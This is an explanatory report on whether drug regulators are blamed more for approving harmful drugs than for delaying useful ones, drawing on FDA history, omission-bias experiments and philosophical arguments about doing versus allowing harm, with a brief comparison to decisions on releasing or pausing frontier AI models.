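# Unequal blame for harmful action and harmful delay in regulatory decisions, from drug approval to frontier AI

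## What is the claim that regulators are blamed for harm but not for delay?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. In 1988 it was reviewing misoprostol, a drug that prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. Arthritis patients often take those painkillers in large doses, and the FDA estimated that the ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year. The agency approved misoprostol that December, nine and a half months after the manufacturer applied. By then the drug was already available in 43 other countries. Sam Kazman tells this story in *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the FDA from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group. He concedes that the review was fast by the agency's standards but still thinks that thousands of people died because of the wait.

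The reviewers could have made two kinds of error. If they had approved misoprostol and it had then injured more people than it protected, they would have made a *release error*, which is allowing a product that turns out to do more harm than good. If they had rejected it, or delayed it while patients bled unnecessarily, they would have made a *delay error*, which is holding back or rejecting a product that would have done more good than harm.

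If misoprostol was as good as Kazman believes, the nine and a half months were a delay error, though perhaps an unavoidable one. Someone has to look at the data to know whether a drug is good, so every review of a good drug involves some delay error. An agency could avoid this error entirely only by approving every drug on the day it arrived. The dispute is therefore about how much delay is justified, and whether something pushes officials to accept far too much of it to avoid a few harmful approvals.

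An official who approves a harmful drug can expect questions from reporters, congressional hearings and perhaps the end of their career, while one who holds back a good drug can expect very little blame, because nobody knows which patients it would have saved. Critics of the FDA have said this for decades, and at least one head of the agency, Alexander Schmidt, said much the same in the 1970s. The critics conclude that fear of blame makes the agency too slow and that people die as a result.

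### The trouble with "Type I" and "Type II"

Most writers on the subject call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors, but they disagree about which is which. The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, call the approval of an unsafe drug a Type II error, as does Williams (2018) in *FDA Policies Kill*. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the free-market foundation FEE, calls it a Type I error. All of these writers think the FDA is too cautious, so readers cannot infer the labels from a writer's view of the agency.

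The terms come from statistics, where a Type I error means rejecting a true null hypothesis (the assumption that a test sets out to challenge) and a Type II error means keeping a false one. Which label a mistake gets therefore depends on the choice of null hypothesis. Approving a useless drug is a Type I error if the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing, but approving a dangerous drug is a Type II error if the null hypothesis is that the drug is safe.

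The term "Type I error" is also used for two different mistakes, approving a useless drug and approving a harmful one. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, by the senior FDA officials Prasad and Makary (2026), uses the statistician's sense, approving a useless drug, to explain why the agency used to want two clinical trials. An inert substance has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial by luck, or 250 in 10,000, but its chance of passing two is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. An inert drug that reaches the market mostly wastes money or keeps patients from something better, which is very different from maiming them. Tabarrok defines a Type I error as approving a "bad" drug, but relies on a statistical analysis by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo in which it means approving an ineffective one. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses *release error* and *delay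 error* from here on instead of Type I and Type II error.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also offer a way to express an imbalance between the errors, using a simplified model of medicine in which only life and death matter. A drug raises a patient's probability of survival by *i* through its benefits and lowers it by *r* through its side effects. A patient who only wants to stay alive takes the drug whenever *i* is larger than *r*. A patient who thinks it worse to die from the drug than from going without it multiplies *r* by a weight *w* greater than 1, and takes the drug only if *i* is larger than *wr*. If *w* is 1.5, a drug with a 15 percent chance of saving the patient and a 10 percent chance of killing him is right at the threshold, although it would raise his chance of survival by five percentage points. In these terms, the complaint about regulators is that blame makes them act as if *w*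 were well above 1 when they choose for everyone else.

### How the FDA came to hold the gate

Before 1938, a company could sell a new drug without federal review. The law changed after a disaster that Junod recounts in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history from the agency itself. In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. It sold the mixture as an "elixir" without testing it on animals or people, and more than 100 people died. The FDA could seize the bottles only on the technicality that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and they contained none.

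Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to send the FDA evidence of safety before it sold a new drug. The agency had sixty days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did not object in that time, the company could sell the drug.

Thalidomide tested this arrangement. In September 1960, the American firm Merrell applied to sell the drug, a sedative on sale in Europe since 1957, in the United States. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had been at the FDA for a month. According to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping Watch*, she later guessed that her colleagues gave it to a newcomer because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. Kelsey found testimonials in the application where she wanted clinical data. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* describes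 how a Merrell executive pressed her with telephone calls, letters and visits, and how she kept asking for better evidence.

In 1961 researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of cases worldwide at more than ten thousand. Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug prevented most of this harm in the United States, but Merrell had given doctors samples to hand out, and some 20,000 American patients had taken it. The FDA's slides *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* report that the agency traced 17 cases of birth defects to the drug. President Kennedy gave Kelsey the highest award open to a federal civil servant, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Defenders of strict drug approval often cite her case, with good reason, because she rightly held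 back a drug under pressure when the rules favoured approving it.

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962, after thalidomide quickly ended years of deadlock. They required companies to show that a new drug works, by "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations. Kazman and Henninger, the latter in *Drug Lag*, both point out that this was an odd response to thalidomide, which was a failure of safety, and which the existing safety law had already kept off the American market. The new requirement addressed a different complaint, which came from Senate hearings that since 1958 had found a great deal of worthless testing, much of it little better than letters from friendly doctors.

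The amendments also ended approval by default. Kelsey had to object to keep thalidomide off the market, but from 1962 a drug could not be sold until the FDA approved it, so a reviewer could hold back any drug by not deciding.

That is still the rule. It is called *premarket approval*, and it means that a company may not sell a product until an authority has approved it. The *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. The government has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but the ban on sale remains if it misses that deadline. In practice the FDA works to looser targets, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser give as about ten months for an ordinary drug and six for one that promises a major advance.

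FDA officials have some say in how much evidence a drug needs for approval. For decades the agency usually wanted two good trials, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one together with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary announced that one trial would be the new default. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that they had offered no evidence for the surge in drug development they predicted. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), reads the draft guidance that followed as widening the circumstances in which one trial is enough. Officials paralysed by fear of approving a harmful drug would be unlikely to propose this change. But officials risk less blame for a general policy than for approving a particular drug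 that goes wrong.

### Four claims in one

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an undated critique of the agency, runs from blame to fear, from fear to delay, and from delay to a net loss of life, all within a few paragraphs. The argument sounds like one thought. It is at least four, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The public, along with the press and politicians, blames officials more for release errors than for delay errors that do as much harm.
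2. Officials expect this.
3. Because they expect it, they decide too slowly, or ask for too much proof, compared with what they would do if blame fell evenly.
4. The extra slowness costs more than it saves.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. People might judge release errors harshly while officials barely notice, since FDA reviewers are immune from legal liability and civil servants with secure jobs can outlast bad press. Henry Miller, who worked at the agency from 1979 to 1994, thinks job security has not made officials indifferent to blame. The critique quotes his story of a supervisor who would not sign off on a new form of insulin after only four months of review. The supervisor agreed that the data were compelling, but worried about how the speed would look if anything went wrong. The story is good evidence that one official acted out of fear of blame, but Miller had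 since become a critic of the agency, and his story does not show how common such supervisors were.

Officials might also fear blame and still decide promptly, since others influence the pace. Companies push for faster decisions, as Merrell did, and so do patients. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the FDA announced a faster process for HIV drugs two weeks after AIDS activists besieged its headquarters in October 1988.

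Where regulators are slow, fear of blame may not be the only cause. A reviewer who applies the 1962 law conscientiously has to ask for trials that can take years, even if she has never worried about bad publicity. She may also share the public's tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting, which psychologists call *omission bias*. Officials with that bias would be too cautious even if nobody would blame them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think both causes operate at the FDA, with the wish to avoid blame compounding an existing bias. The distinction matters in practice because shielding officials from blame would not remove a bias they sincerely hold.

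Delay caused by fear might still do more good than harm, since a nervous reviewer who asks for one more study will sometimes find a problem. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite work by Olson on 381 drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, in which the drugs with long FDA reviews went on to cause fewer adverse reactions. Whether the harm avoided outweighs the benefit postponed has to be calculated, and the answer may differ by disease. According to the analysis Tabarrok relies on, trials for pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone who has it at an advanced stage, should tolerate a 27.9 percent chance of passing an ineffective drug, compared with the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, the recommended figure is 1.2 percent. Evidence about who gets blamed can't settle whether a delay does more good than harm, and an approval process could cause many deaths through delay even if no regulator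 was afraid of blame.

### The same question for frontier AI

Similar decisions now arise for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer *releases* a model by making it available to some or all people outside the company. A *pause* is a decision by the developer or a government to stop or postpone a model's training, release or use. Releasing a model could be a mistake if it helps someone carry out an attack, and pausing could be a mistake if the model would have sped up the search for a cure. If the pattern that critics see in drug approval also held for AI, people would be blamed for releasing models but not for pausing them, and useful models would arrive too late. But the United States has no agency that must approve each model before release, as the FDA must approve each drug. A developer can ordinarily go ahead unless somebody intervenes,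 which is closer to a drug company's position before 1938 than at any time since. Holding a model back is then the more visible action, so it is not obvious that blame would follow the pattern critics describe for drugs.

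## Do people blame harmful action more than harmful inaction?

The case against the FDA rests on the claim that the public blames officials more for a release error than for a delay error that does as much harm. Psychologists have tested a more general version since about 1990. They describe someone who does harm by acting and someone who knowingly lets the same harm happen, and ask people how badly each behaved. On average, people judge the one who acted more harshly, as the idea of omission bias predicts. But the difference is moderate, many people show none, and it seems to be smaller when the person who stood by had a responsibility to step in, which a drug official may well have.

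### The first experiments

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students a story about a tennis tournament. John, the best player at a local club, plays Ivan Lendl, a famous professional, in the final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. The students read all the endings side by side and rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral at all) to -100.

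Of the 57 students, 37 (65 percent) thought John behaved less badly when he kept quiet, and only one thought the reverse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident wants to protect a man she knows, so she either lies to the police or says nothing, and an innocent driver is fined. Here 39 students (68 percent) judged silence less bad than lying, and nobody judged it worse. Among the students who made a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points. When asked what John should owe if Lendl sued, 34 students wanted a larger penalty for recommending the dressing, 14 wanted the same penalty in both cases, and none wanted a larger one for silence.

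The students may have thought that someone who speaks up must want the harm more. To test this, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Of 36 new students, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether or not he got to speak. Ten of those 33 still called the recommendation more immoral than the silence, and none called the silence more immoral. That is 30 percent, down from 65 percent earlier. Beliefs about intention may explain some of the drop, but Spranca and colleagues had also changed how they asked the question and no longer told the students how the dinner turned out.

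They then asked 48 students to make the decision themselves. In the scenario, an infection has a 20 percent chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would certainly prevent this, but has a 15 percent chance of causing brain damage itself. The students rated treating and not treating from the position of a physician, a patient, and a public health official choosing for many patients, then repeated the ratings with the two percentages swapped. Averaged over both versions, they rated inaction 16 points better than action on a 200-point scale. But few students let this change their decision. They preferred inaction when it was more dangerous in 19 of 144 comparisons (13 percent), and treatment when it was more dangerous in 3 of 144 (2 percent). One student who chose the more dangerous inaction admitted that treatment was slightly safer, "but the blame would be yours if brain damage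 occurred".

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, studied a choice closer to a regulator's. They told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it entirely but kill some children through side effects. They then asked how many vaccine deaths the government should tolerate before giving up on a compulsory programme. Someone who wanted only to minimise deaths would answer nine. Only 9 percent of the students answered nine or more, while 57 percent gave a number from one to eight and 23 percent would tolerate no vaccine deaths. Some students objected to compulsion itself, so omission bias doesn't explain every low answer. But when Ritov and Baron specified that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47 percent accepted the maximum.

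In a second experiment, participants would on average vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 children in 10,000, and they would support a vaccination law up to about the same figure. Ritov and Baron also described a vaccine that had no side effects but sometimes failed, so that some vaccinated children still died of the disease. Participants would accept more deaths from these failures, about seven in 10,000, even though a child dies in either case.

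Uncertainty made participants more reluctant to vaccinate. Ritov and Baron told them that only 100 in 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, that no test could identify these children, and that the overall risk was unchanged. This information was useless for the decision, but the number of vaccine deaths participants would tolerate when deciding for their own child fell from about 5.5 to 4.4. The number did not change when they were told the same about susceptibility to the disease. If drug reviewers think this way, they will give more weight to unanswered questions about a drug than to unanswered questions about the disease. There will always be unanswered questions about a drug, because a reviewer can always think of some group of patients that the trials did not study.

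Ritov and Baron saw a similar imbalance in American law. Sabin's oral polio vaccine occasionally causes polio, and courts had held its producer liable for those cases. The older Salk vaccine was on the whole less safe, because it sometimes failed to prevent polio, but Ritov and Baron knew of no lawsuits over those failures. Lederle, the only American manufacturer of the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine in 1987, set aside 70 percent of the vaccine's price to cover lawsuits. A company that decided not to make a vaccine did not risk such lawsuits.

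### How large is the difference?

The students in the tennis study could directly compare John's speech with his silence. The public can't make that comparison for a drug agency, because nobody can see both a world where the FDA approved misoprostol at once and one where it took nine and a half months. Critics of the early studies suspected that the bias might appear only when people see both cases together.

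Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested this by repeating the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting data so that they could not change them to fit the results. The bias appeared again. They report its size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary). For ratings of immorality, *d* was 0.45 in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. For the compensation participants would award the victim, it was 0.53 and 0.40.

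A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a similar figure. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an overall difference of 0.45 in Hedges' *g*, a measure closely related to Cohen's *d*. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be quite small or fairly large. Some tests suggested that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, which would inflate the estimate, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

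Suppose that people's ratings follow a bell curve, and we pick at random one person who judged a harmful action and another who judged an equally harmful inaction. With a difference of 0.45, the first person would give the harsher rating about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias. At the ends of the confidence interval, the figure would be 54 or 71.

A bias of this size could matter to an official whom millions of people may judge, but it is far smaller than the difference in blame that the FDA's critics describe. If officials do face such unequal blame, omission bias can explain only part of it. Participants in these experiments know who was harmed and that the person who stood by could have prevented it, whereas people whose relatives died waiting for a drug often don't know that the drug existed or that it would have worked.

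Yeung and colleagues also found stronger effects when people judged someone's morality or blame than when they made decisions themselves. The argument about regulators holds only if the public judges harmful action more harshly than harmful inaction and officials choose inaction because of that. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) argue in *The omission strategy* that people who prefer to do harm by omission do so because of how others judge acts and omissions. If so, an official could choose delay to avoid blame without personally seeing any moral difference between a release error and a delay error.

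### Why people are harder on the person who acts

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations. One is that people see an action as more of a cause than an inaction. Of the 26 students in the tennis study who showed the bias and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John did more to cause the outcome when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified the harsher rating. To them, Lendl's own choice of dressing seemed to make John less responsible when he stayed silent. Similarly, when a patient dies of heart failure or cancer while waiting for a drug to be approved, people could see the disease as the cause and hold the reviewer who delayed the drug less responsible.

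The second explanation is that people think someone who acts is more likely to have meant the harm. Jamison and colleagues found that participants saw more intention in the action than in the inaction, by 0.28 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.58 in the witness story, although both stories explicitly describe what the character wants. This explanation applies less well to regulators, because hardly anyone believes that officials mean to kill patients, either by approving a drug or by delaying it.

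The third is that social norms forbid many harmful actions but require few helpful ones. Most places outlaw theft, but few require a passer-by to return what a thief took. On this view, people blame whoever breaks a rule, and harmful action breaks a rule more often than harmful inaction does. When a rule does require action, people blame the person who fails to act. If a man promises to water his neighbour's plants but forgets and they die, people blame him and not everyone else on the street who didn't water them.

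An experiment with 210 volunteers from the Monash Laboratory for Experimental Economics in Australia tested the norm explanation with real money. The volunteers played in groups of five for 12 or 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every player received about 200 units of experimental currency, worth 12 Australian cents each, and a computer assigned roles at random. One player could press a red button, which earned that player 40 units and cost a victim 120. Two others could then press a green button, which restored the victim's money but cost 40 units, split between them if both pressed. If the first player pressed red and neither of the others pressed green, the victim lost the money through one action and two omissions.

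The fifth player, a bystander, could then propose a fine of up to 30 units for the red player and for each player who had refused to press green. If the victim agreed, the fines took effect, and the bystander and the victim together paid one unit for every three they took away. In a second version, the victim lost units only if two red players pressed and a single green player refused to. Punishing the omission was cheaper than punishing the actions in this version, because there was only one omitter to fine.

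Players still punished the actions more. In the first version, 27 of the 35 groups that faced such a choice proposed larger fines for actions than for omissions, as did 32 of 37 in the second. Cost mattered somewhat, but less than whether the player had acted.

Many bystanders punished omissions as well as actions. Of the 179 people who had at least one chance to fine both kinds of player, 110 proposed some punishment, and 86 of those 110 fined someone for an omission at least once. Afterwards, 51 percent of players said it was fairer to punish someone for pressing red than for refusing to press green, 30 percent thought the two equally fair, and 19 percent thought it fairer to punish the refusal. The researchers estimated that a person who most strongly believed it was fairer to punish actions would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an action than an omission, while a person who thought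 both equally fair would spend 0.6 units more.

This fits the norm explanation but does not prove it, because players gave their views on fairness after the game and may have been justifying what they had already done. A follow-up with 138 people also asked about causation. On a scale from 1 to 7, players agreed more strongly that pressing red was a cause of the loss (5.3) than that failing to press green was (4.4). Those who saw a bigger causal difference did not reliably punish actions more, although with only 23 groups, a connection could easily have gone undetected. All 23 groups fined actions more heavily than omissions on average.

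Several things may explain why so many players punished omitters. A game about coloured buttons has no settled rules, so people had to work out for themselves what the green players owed the victim. The green players' assigned role also allowed them only one action, rescuing the victim, and everybody could see that they had refused. Outside the laboratory, people often cannot tell whether someone chose not to help or never noticed the problem. DeScioli and other colleagues have found that people condemn an omission more when it leaves a physical trace. A drug application that sits in a reviewer's office leaves a dated record, though few members of the public will ever read it.

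### When inaction attracts as much blame, or more

The vaccination studies have drawn the most criticism. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) surveyed 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. They argue that the earlier questionnaires made reluctance look widespread, partly by asking participants to trade off small probabilities that few people can handle. Participants' choices followed the regret they expected to feel if things went wrong, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. They conclude that there is no convincing evidence that a general omission bias plays any important role in vaccination decisions.

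Connolly and Reb's criticism weakens the claim about blame less, because they studied what people choose for a child, while the tennis and witness stories are about how people judge somebody else and involve no probabilities. The vaccination questionnaires also still have some value, since several studies have found that people who show the bias in hypothetical questions are less likely to vaccinate in real life. But Connolly and Reb give a good reason not to assume that officials choose inaction just because it is inaction. On their account, officials would hurry if they expected to regret a delay more than a bad approval.

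A later experiment found no omission bias. In *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020) asked 202 women to imagine that their one-year-old had fallen ill, either from a vaccine or from a disease that the vaccine would have prevented. The women rated the severity of 24 symptoms, such as a cough or a headache, and later tried to remember them. They rated the symptoms as equally severe in both cases and remembered them equally well. The result casts doubt on the idea that anti-vaccine stories spread because side effects seem worse or are easier to remember. It provides little evidence about blame, because Jiménez and colleagues never asked whose fault the illness was. A parent can think a cough is equally bad either way and still feel guiltier if the vaccine caused it. Jiménez and colleagues also caution that their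 sample may have been too small to detect a small or medium effect, and the effect in the meta-analysis is about that size.

People may also give credit for good actions, which would offset some of the blame for bad ones. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) found that people always judged acts more harshly than omissions when they led to the worse of two outcomes, but that the difference shrank or reversed when they led to the better one. By this logic, an official who approves a successful drug might earn more praise than one who merely doesn't block it. But the evidence suggests that praise does not make up for blame. Spranca and colleagues described a mechanic who could switch a runaway train between a track with two workers and a track with three. When ranking his conduct, 12 of 32 students marked him down for switching towards the three without giving him matching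 credit for switching towards the two. Only one student did the opposite.

Earlier results also affect whether people expect action or inaction to cause more regret. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, told Dutch students about two football coaches whose teams had both lost 3-0. One coach had brought in three new players for the match and the other had kept the same team. The students were asked which coach would feel more regret. When they knew nothing about earlier matches, about three quarters (calculated from the published test statistics) chose the coach who had made changes. If both teams had won their previous match 4-0, about nine in ten chose him. But if both had lost their previous match 4-0, about two thirds chose the coach who had kept the same team.

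An *action bias* is a preference for doing something over doing nothing, even when acting doesn't help. One possible reason for it, Zeelenberg and colleagues argue, is that people expect a change after a bad result, so carrying on as before becomes the abnormal choice that needs explaining. But they asked about regret, which can differ from blame. Jamison and colleagues expected participants to think that John and the witness would regret acting more than staying silent. They found a small difference in the opposite direction, even though the same participants judged the actions more immoral.

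If blame follows the pattern of the football coaches, officials should find delay harder to defend in an epidemic, when people are already dying and the public expects change. The AIDS activists who protested at the FDA in 1988 were in that position. But the same reasoning can favour delay. When the last bad result was a drug that injured people, the public expects more caution, and an official who keeps approving drugs at the old pace is in the same position as a coach who keeps the same team after a loss.

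### Does a regulator have a duty to act?

John had no particular obligation to look after Lendl, whereas a reviewer at a drug agency is paid to make decisions about drugs. Several researchers have found that this kind of difference matters. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim, such as whether they were friends or strangers and whether one was the other's superior. Participants judged acts more harshly than omissions, but the gap was smaller when the person's role carried more responsibility. In those cases, participants seemed to pay more attention to the outcome and less to whether the person had broken a prohibition. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which the bias favoured action when the decision-maker was in a position of responsibility.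 Yeung and colleagues also found signs in their meta-analysis that responsibility matters, but they had too few studies to be sure.

However, one study found no sign that imagining oneself as an official removes the bias toward inaction. When Spranca and colleagues asked students to decide about the risky procedure, the students favoured inaction by 23 points in the role of a public health official and by 11 points in the role of a physician. The difference between the roles was not statistically reliable, so it does not show that officials are especially prone to the bias.

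What people think an official's duty requires may matter more than whether they think the official has one. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) describe an earlier theory on which people hold authorities more responsible than others, and each social role has its own norms. The FDA's role has at least two, which are to keep harmful and useless drugs off the market and to decide on applications within a reasonable time. If people think the agency's main job is to block dangerous drugs, they will see an official who approves a dangerous drug as failing at the job, and an official who asks for another trial as conscientious. A strong sense of the official's duty would then widen the gap in blame. It would narrow the gap only if people also thought that the official owed patients a prompt decision.

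American law supports both expectations, but not equally. A drug stays banned from sale even after the government misses its deadline to decide, so the harm from a late decision falls on patients.

It also isn't obvious that holding back a drug is an omission. Another story Spranca and colleagues used concerns a soldier who does not want to receive a radio message ordering him on a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna already points the wrong way, and he leaves it like that. In another, he happens to be standing between the antenna and a signal that would otherwise arrive, and he stays there. The soldier does nothing in either version, but 14 of 27 students thought he behaved worse when he was blocking the signal.

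A regulator who delays a good drug resembles the soldier who blocks the signal, because the company wants to sell the drug, doctors want to prescribe it, and they would do so if the agency did not exist. People who see the delay this way have reason to blame an official for it almost as much as for a bad approval. But people who think of illness as a misfortune that was there before the regulator got involved will see the regulator as the other soldier, who merely left things as they were, and they have reason to excuse the delay.

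## Is it a mistake to weigh harm from action more heavily?

Many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, so they dispute that omission bias is a mistake, as the word "bias" implies. If they are right, a drug agency that accepts more deaths from disease to cause fewer deaths from drugs may be doing what it should. But their argument supports an official who holds back a drug because she sincerely thinks it is worse to cause a death, but not one who does so because he fears for his job.

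### What the weight does

The weight *w* in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model makes the disagreement precise. In that model, a drug saves a patient with probability *i* and kills her with probability *r*. If her chance of surviving without it is *s*, and survival is worth 1 and death from the disease 0, then taking the drug is worth

*s* + *i* − *w* × *r*

and not taking it is worth *s*.

The drug in the earlier example has a 15 percent chance of saving the patient and a 10 percent chance of killing her. Suppose she has a 40 percent chance of surviving without it. If *w* is 1, the drug is worth 0.45 to her, which is her real chance of survival with it, and she takes it. If *w* is 1.5, the drug is worth 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40, the same as going without, because she counts a death from the drug as half a life worse than a death from the disease. If *w* is 2, the drug is worth 0.35 and she refuses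 it, although she is more likely to die without it.

A regulator who uses a weight *w* above 1 rejects every drug that saves more people than it kills but fewer than *w* times as many. With a weight of 2, the regulator would reject a drug that saves 190 of every 1,000 patients and kills 100. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a similar choice faced by Zeckhauser's wife, Sally, who had stage 3 breast cancer. Her doctors said that a bone marrow transplant killed 4 percent of patients and that they did not like to perform it. When the couple pressed them, they guessed that it would also give her a 10 percent better chance of survival. She had the transplant and recovered. One recovery cannot confirm the doctors' guess, but on their figures anyone with a weight above 2.5 would have refused the transplant.

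Giving harm from action a high weight can lead to odd choices. *The Application Matters* (2026) retells an example by the statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil, in which a man has to play Russian roulette. His gun has six chambers, one of them loaded, and he may swap it for a gun with seven chambers, also with one loaded. If the two guns are independent, swapping saves him in 6 of 42 cases and kills him in 5 cases where he would otherwise have survived. If deaths caused by swapping count double, those 5 cases count as 10, which outweighs the 6 in which he is saved, so he should keep the deadlier gun. Defenders of unequal weights reply that a weight can be right for a doctor even if it is wrong for a roulette player.

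Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, points out that weighing harm from action more heavily can make a doctor's choice depend on which drug was discovered first. For example, an old drug might save 10 percent of patients and a new one 20 percent, but half of the patients whom the old drug saves would die on the new one. Switching would then rescue 15 percent of patients and lose 5 percent, so a doctor who weighs the losses more than three times as heavily as the rescues would stay with the old drug. If chemists had discovered the new drug first, the same doctor would stay with that one. Strzalecki thinks there may be a better case for the extra weight when the alternative is no treatment.

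He also points out that clinical trials cannot measure everything a regulator needs to apply the weight. A trial compares how many people die with and without a drug, which gives the difference between *i* and *r* but not their separate values. A drug that saves 5 patients in 100 and kills none produces the same death count as one that saves 15 and kills 10. A regulator with a weight of 1 can treat these drugs alike, but one with a weight of 1.5 needs to tell them apart. Doctors can sometimes trace a death to a drug because the side effect is unusual, but this would be hard if a heart drug caused ordinary heart attacks.

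### The case for equal weights

Jonathan Baron, who co-wrote the tennis and vaccination studies, argues that only consequences should count, because the point of a decision is to bring about outcomes people care about. On this view, a patient who dies from a drug loses the same thing as a patient who dies waiting for one. A rule that accepts more deaths overall so that fewer result from action therefore gives people less of what they care about. Baron thinks that "do no harm" is usually a good rule of thumb, but that people go wrong by following it when it doesn't lead to better outcomes.

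In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Joe Carlsmith objects that the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. The patient in the example above has a 60 percent chance of dying without the drug and a 55 percent chance with it. It would be strange to tell her that 60 percent is better because none of that risk comes from the drug. Viscusi and Zeckhauser agree, and set *w* at 1.

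People who believe in a right not to be killed will reject Baron's starting point, since they think that how a death comes about matters as well as how many people die. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, offer an argument meant to persuade them too. They ask whether a state may refuse to execute murderers if each execution would prevent some eighteen murders, as one contested study had estimated. Their argument about governments does not depend on that estimate:

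1. A government always has some policy on the matters it regulates. If it punishes murder with prison alone, it has chosen one set of measures over another, and leaving an old law in place is also a choice.
2. When a government permits or forbids something, it hands out legal rights. A court that lets a factory pollute has given the factory a right to pollute, which is not the same as doing nothing.
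3. The usual reasons for excusing omissions apply to private people. Someone who attacks a stranger shows a worse character than someone who fails to help one, a duty to help everybody would leave people little freedom, and a legal system could not examine everything that everybody failed to do. But an official whose job is to protect people cannot complain that protecting them restricts her freedom, and her character does not determine whether a policy is good.
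4. A government must therefore justify the deaths that its policies lead to, and cannot do so by calling them the result of an omission.

Sunstein and Vermeule's argument fits drug approval even better than it fits the death penalty. The law forbids companies to sell an unapproved drug, so the government is blocking patients' access to it, not just failing to help them. The argument applies equally to lax regulators, and one of their examples is an agency that refuses to adopt drug-safety rules that would save lives.

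A weight of 1 also does not require an agency to make both errors equally often. Sunstein and Vermeule draw a comparison with the rule that a jury must acquit if it has a reasonable doubt. They think one can defend this rule by arguing that false convictions do more damage than false acquittals, without claiming that an acquittal is an omission. An agency could likewise demand strong evidence on the grounds that a typical release error does more damage than a typical delay error, but it would have to show that this is true.

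### Doing harm and allowing it

In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Adam Hosein argues that Sunstein and Vermeule have refuted the distinction between acts and omissions, when the one that matters is between doing harm and allowing it. An omission can be a way of doing harm. If a driver has accidentally mounted the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian, he kills the pedestrian by failing to steer away. Sunstein and Vermeule show that governments are always acting, but it does not follow that governments do every harm they could have prevented.

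Hosein's main example is a rescuer who can reach five drowning people only by running over an injured man in the road. Most people think she must not do it, and Hosein thinks the same is true if she is a police officer on duty. Her job strengthens both her reasons to save the five and her reasons not to kill the one, so the balance doesn't change. If he is right, harm from action should get more than five times the weight of harm from inaction in this case.

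*Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two similar cases from Philippa Foot. In one, rioters will kill five people unless a judge frames and executes an innocent man. In the other, a trolley will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. Foot thought that the driver may turn but the judge may not frame the man, because the judge would be killing one person to avoid letting five die, while the driver will kill somebody whatever he does. Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, who would be killing one person to save five. Many people still thought it permissible to turn the trolley, so the difference between doing and allowing harm cannot explain all of these judgments by itself.

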